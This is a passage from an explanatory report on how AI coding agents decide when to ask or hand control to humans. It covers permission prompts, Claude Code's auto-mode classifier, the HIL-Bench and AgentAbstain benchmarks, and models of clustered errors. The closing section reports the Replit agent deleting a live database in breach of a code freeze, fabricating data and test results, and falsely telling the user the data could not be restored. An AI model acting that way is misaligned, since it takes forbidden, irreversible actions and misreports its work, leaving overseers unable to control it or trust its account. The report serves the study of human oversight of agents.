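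The rule also assumes that the cost of labour stays the same however often the model escalates. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many she has already handled. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a reviewer should spend her time on cases where she can do something about an error, not simply on those most likely to be wrong. A dispatcher can easily fix a plan that breaks a rule she knows about, but she may have nothing to add to one that is risky because of tomorrow's weather.

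A planner that lacks the dispatcher's facts has no hint to rely on. Like the robot that didn't know the microwave was sparking, it can't use its own confidence or conformal prediction to find out what it is missing. The company could at least use past rejections to correct the planner's estimates. Suppose the planner gives a route a 97% chance of working. It would then escalate only if an error cost more than about 33 times as much as asking. If dispatchers had rejected one in ten plans that looked this safe, the planner should use 90% instead and escalate whenever an error costs more than ten times as much as asking.

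## Coding agents and the decision to ask or to step in

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands to build or change software. Its operator is usually the developer who gave it the task. Like a route planner, it often lacks facts that only a person knows. A dispatcher can review the route planner's whole plan before any van leaves, but a coding agent acts as it goes, sometimes hundreds of times in a session, and a single command can delete data. Its designers have to decide when it should ask a question and which actions need permission.

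### How control returns to the developer

Claude Code, the coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It can also stop to ask a question or present a plan, and the developer can interrupt it at any moment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a language model to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the developer. The most common causes were as follows:

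| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the developer interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | She had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | She wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
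| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and distinguish pausing an agent from taking over its work. By that standard, about one interruption in seven is a takeover, because the developer goes on to do the work herself. In the largest group of interruptions, the developer supplies something the agent should perhaps have asked about.

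Developers also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes developers miss while doing something else.

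It is just as hard to judge an agent's questions by counting them. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which could mean that it recognises its limits or merely that it struggles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, separated these explanations using a maze in which either an agent or a person could walk to the target. Three capable models involved the person in 78–83% of first moves when the person was closer, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model asked for the person's help about equally often wherever the two were standing. The study was small and four of its authors played the human part, but it shows why an evaluator must know when help would have been useful before interpreting how often an agent asks.

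### Why approval prompts catch so little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because plans are easier to judge than commands or are more often wrong.

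Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people were reading permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Most were rubber-stamping the requests, which, as in Tong's warehouse, came with every action and so didn't warn them which actions were dangerous.

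Many developers avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 43% of command-line users have written rules that approve, for example, any command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or contact a server.

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", which it made the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026. A separate classifier model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to asking for approval. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

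The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing. On these commands, at least, the testers had little information that the AI lacked, because anyone who read the text could see the danger.

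The comparison is limited because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the database. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Finally, the testers saw prompts constantly. In auto mode a prompt is rare and follows a series of blocks, so a developer might read it more carefully.

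Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work. Although Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer-running agents, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

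The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant confirmation, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the user's environment. A command to empty a table called "customers_old" looks like routine cleanup unless you know that the billing system still reads it. The developer may know this, but no check of the command's text can reveal it, so the agent would have to ask.

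### A benchmark for asking at the right time

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents recognise such gaps. They took 300 tasks that strong models could usually solve, half software repairs and half database queries. They then had specialists remove or obscure 1,131 pieces of necessary information. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick" in a database of motor races. Ambiguous requests make up 36% and contradictions 22%.

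The agent can send questions to a simulated colleague, a language model that has been given the missing information. If a question asks for some of that information, the colleague provides it. Otherwise, it replies only that the question is irrelevant. The researchers excluded gaps that an agent could fill by searching the files or guessing a common default, so it can't reliably finish a task without asking.

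Most of the gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the request for a database query but not inspect the database, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. So a developer can't solve the problem just by having the agent ask all its questions at the start.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision P is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall R is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. The score is their harmonic mean,

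Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which stays low if either one is low. Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks four questions and resolves three gaps has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and a score of 67%. One that asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps has a higher recall, 80%, but a precision of only 8% and a score of 14.5%.

Each agent had three attempts at every task and passed if any attempt was right:

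| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions on target | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
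| **Software repairs** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

A task needs every gap filled, so an agent that resolves 61% of the gaps can still fail most tasks. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently, it would resolve them all in about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts on about 36% of tasks, close to Claude's 39%. Agents can therefore have low pass rates even if they ask most of the necessary questions.

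The two GPT models asked one or two questions per task, though there were nearly four gaps per task. Trinh and colleagues found that these models usually proceeded on a false belief without noticing that anything was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column that was listed as nonexistent in its instructions. Claude asked 4.7 questions per software task, more than the number of gaps, but only about a quarter of its questions were on target. It also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. An agent may therefore detect its uncertainty and still fail to ask a useful question.

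Ask-F1 doesn't always rank agents by how useful they are. On software repairs, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 score and the highest pass rate, though it passed only about six more tasks than Gemini. Ask-F1 also counts every gap equally, whereas the regret measure in Ask2Decide gives a fact more weight if it changes the best plan.

The simulated colleague is stricter than a real one. It rejects broad questions that a person would try to answer, and in validation it failed to recognize 9% of the questions that did target a gap. It is also more helpful, because it replies at once and is always right, while Tang and colleagues' participants often rejected a plan without saying what was wrong. The results are a better measure of whether agents notice gaps than of how a project with real colleagues would turn out.

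Newer models have improved most on software. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks and resolved 55% of their gaps, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15%. On database queries, Opus 4.7 passed 39%, no better than its predecessor, and GPT-5.5 passed 27%. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* gives Opus 4.7 a combined pass rate of 27.7% (±5.3 points) and Opus 4.6 24.3%, so the improvement could be chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

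### Training an agent to ask

Agents may ask poorly because their training rewards them for finishing tasks, whether they succeed through a lucky guess or a good question. Trinh and colleagues tried to correct this in Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with 120 tasks for training and 30 separate tasks for testing of each type. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

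With four gaps, an agent that asked five questions and found three of the gaps would score 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. Finding another gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a wasted question subtracts 0.1, so a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. That threshold is low, and a busy developer might prefer a larger penalty for wasted questions.

After training, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and passed more of the test tasks. The reward did not include passing, so the higher pass rate probably came from better questions. Training only on database queries also improved software repairs, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. This suggests that the model learned something general about noticing missing information. But with 30 test tasks of each type, one extra pass raises the rate by 3.3 percentage points, so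 the experiment measures the effect only roughly. It also used the same simulated colleague for training and testing, so the model may have learned partly how to phrase questions for that colleague.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

An agent can ask a good question too late. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, describe a user asking an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat was available, and only then reported the problem, which left the user with no flight.

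The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and random choices would get at most 25% right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at refusing or asking when they should.

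In the flight example, the agent could have checked for seats before cancelling anything. The order of steps matters as much as the threshold for asking, because an agent that does reversible work first has more chances to find a problem while asking can still help. A designer can enforce part of this order by requiring approval just before an irreversible step, however confident the agent is.

### When one error makes the next more likely

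If the agent doesn't ask, the developer has to decide when to step in. Yan and colleagues give an example from a recorded session on a Microsoft software library. The agent tried to read a script from the wrong location after it had already found the right one. Later it reported that a set-up step was missing, although the step was in the file it had inspected. Neither mistake is serious alone, but together they might make the developer wonder whether the agent has lost track of the project.

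They model this with a Hawkes process, a description of random events in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further ones. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t − t<sub>i</sub>)),

where μ is the background rate, the sum covers all earlier errors at times t<sub>i</sub>, α is the increase after each error and β sets how fast that increase fades. Yan and colleagues track two kinds of error, false beliefs about the project and actions that can't work, and let each kind raise the rate of both.

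For a small example with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes 1.2 errors an hour when nothing has gone wrong recently. Each error adds 3.6 an hour, and this addition shrinks by about 63% every ten minutes:

| Situation | Errors per hour | Chance of an error in the next 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No recent errors | 1.2 | 18% |
| Just after one error | 4.8 | 44% |
| 10 minutes later, with no further error | 2.5 | 29% |
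| 30 minutes later, with no further error | 1.4 | 20% |
| Just after a second error, 10 minutes after the first | 6.1 | 51% |

A developer who thinks supervising is worthwhile at a 40% risk but not at 25% would step in after the first error and return control within half an hour if nothing else went wrong. Claude Code uses a cruder version of this idea. It falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, regardless of how long ago they happened.

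Two sets of records suggest that errors come in clusters. The first contains 163 coding sessions. In the small test mentioned earlier, knowing the error history improved the log likelihood of predictions of when errors occurred by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), equivalent to making the observed record about 21% more likely for each of the 52 errors. The second contains 9,017 decisions by agents working on tasks with competing goals, including 270 failures. The gain there was about 15% per failure.

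Neither result shows that one error causes the next. A difficult part of a project could produce several errors in a row even if each arose independently. Correcting the first error prevents later ones if that error would have misled the agent. If the errors arise because the code is hard, correcting one does little to prevent others, although the developer may still do better to take over until the hard part is finished.

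Yan and colleagues cite experiments that support a causal effect. When researchers placed wrong steps in a model's context, its later answers became less accurate. But the effect was absent in the tested models that reasoned before answering, as many coding agents now do. The error labels are also provisional, and the researchers tried other versions of their model before settling on the larger test set.

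### Choosing when to take over and when to let go

The second half of the paper covers what a supervisor should do if errors do behave this way. She chooses how much effort to put into checking, how urgently to take over and how urgently to return control. Her time costs money, each transfer of control has a fee, and errors damage the project and make its progress less predictable. Checking reduces the extra risk from earlier errors but doesn't change the background rate. In the invented example, checking at half effort just after an error would lower the error rate from 4.8 to 3.0 an hour, and checking at full effort would lower it to 1.2.

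The supervisor sets the rate at which control transfers, not the exact time. If she sets the rate at 0.2 per minute, control passes after five minutes on average, but there is a 37% chance that it takes longer than that. Yan and colleagues therefore say that a critical error may need a separate, immediate override.

They trained a program to make these choices in a simulated project. It saw the times of past errors but not the true error rate. The results include all benefits and costs, and a number closer to zero is better:

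| Policy | Agent in control at the start | Human in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy that remembers when errors occurred | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy that knows only how many occurred | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never transfer control | −98.1 | −96.0 |

Without information about when errors occurred, the learned policy did worse than a human who kept control throughout. The right amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began with the agent in control, the human was in charge for 0.9% of the time when errors had half their normal effect on later ones, 46% at the normal strength and 74% at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of the human's time from 25% below normal to 25% above reduced the human's share from 76% to 14%. A company that wanted to use such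 a policy would first have to measure these quantities, and nobody has measured how much checking reduces later errors in real coding sessions.

All these control results are synthetic, and they assume that the supervisor sees each error as soon as it happens. A developer often finds a mistake only when a test fails or a colleague complains. In the invented example, if the developer discovers an error 30 minutes late, about 95% of the further errors it directly triggers will already have occurred. Taking over then may be worthwhile to repair the damage, but it does little to prevent more. Yan and colleagues suggest that such delays may make sustained checking more valuable than waiting for a warning.

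Real developers may also lose track of the agent's work. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026. A developer who returns after that long has to work out what the agent changed and why before she can improve on it. The model's fee for each transfer could represent this effort, but the fee is fixed, and catching up takes more work the longer she has been away.

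### Why an instruction is weaker than a permission

In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to Tom's Hardware, he discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the test.

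The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but this is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can generate a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The account of the freeze comes mainly from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

The freeze was a clear transfer condition because every change needed approval, but it existed only as text that the agent had to interpret and follow. With a permission, a separate program enforces the limit. If the agent's password lets it read the live database but not change it, the database rejects a deletion whatever the agent has concluded about its instructions.

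Rare lapses add up when an agent runs many commands. Suppose one command in 10,000 violates a freeze. The chance of at least one violation in 10,000 commands is then 63%. A classifier that caught 89% of violations would reduce this to about 10%. A correctly configured permission would reduce it to zero for the actions it covers.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. Masad said this was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically", according to NDTV. The company also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Anthropic has since added rules to auto mode that forbid certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, even when the user requests them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

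Someone still has to set the permission correctly. A freeze is often temporary and known only to the operator, so she or her company needs an easy way to enforce it through the agent's permissions. Developers who start sessions with all checks disabled lose much of this protection, unless the limit lies outside the agent's own settings, as with a read-only password. Permissions also can't replace judgement, because an agent allowed to edit a file can still edit it wrongly. For this reason, Yan and colleagues treat permissions as the first defence and supervision as a way to handle the remaining risks.

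Yan and colleagues note that the Replit agent had already fabricated data and test results, so a supervisor who counted recent errors might have taken over before the deletion. Once the deletion began, there was probably no time to interrupt it.

Afterwards, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. A developer who takes over from a failing agent needs logs and backups that she can inspect without the agent's help, because the agent's account of the damage may also be wrong.
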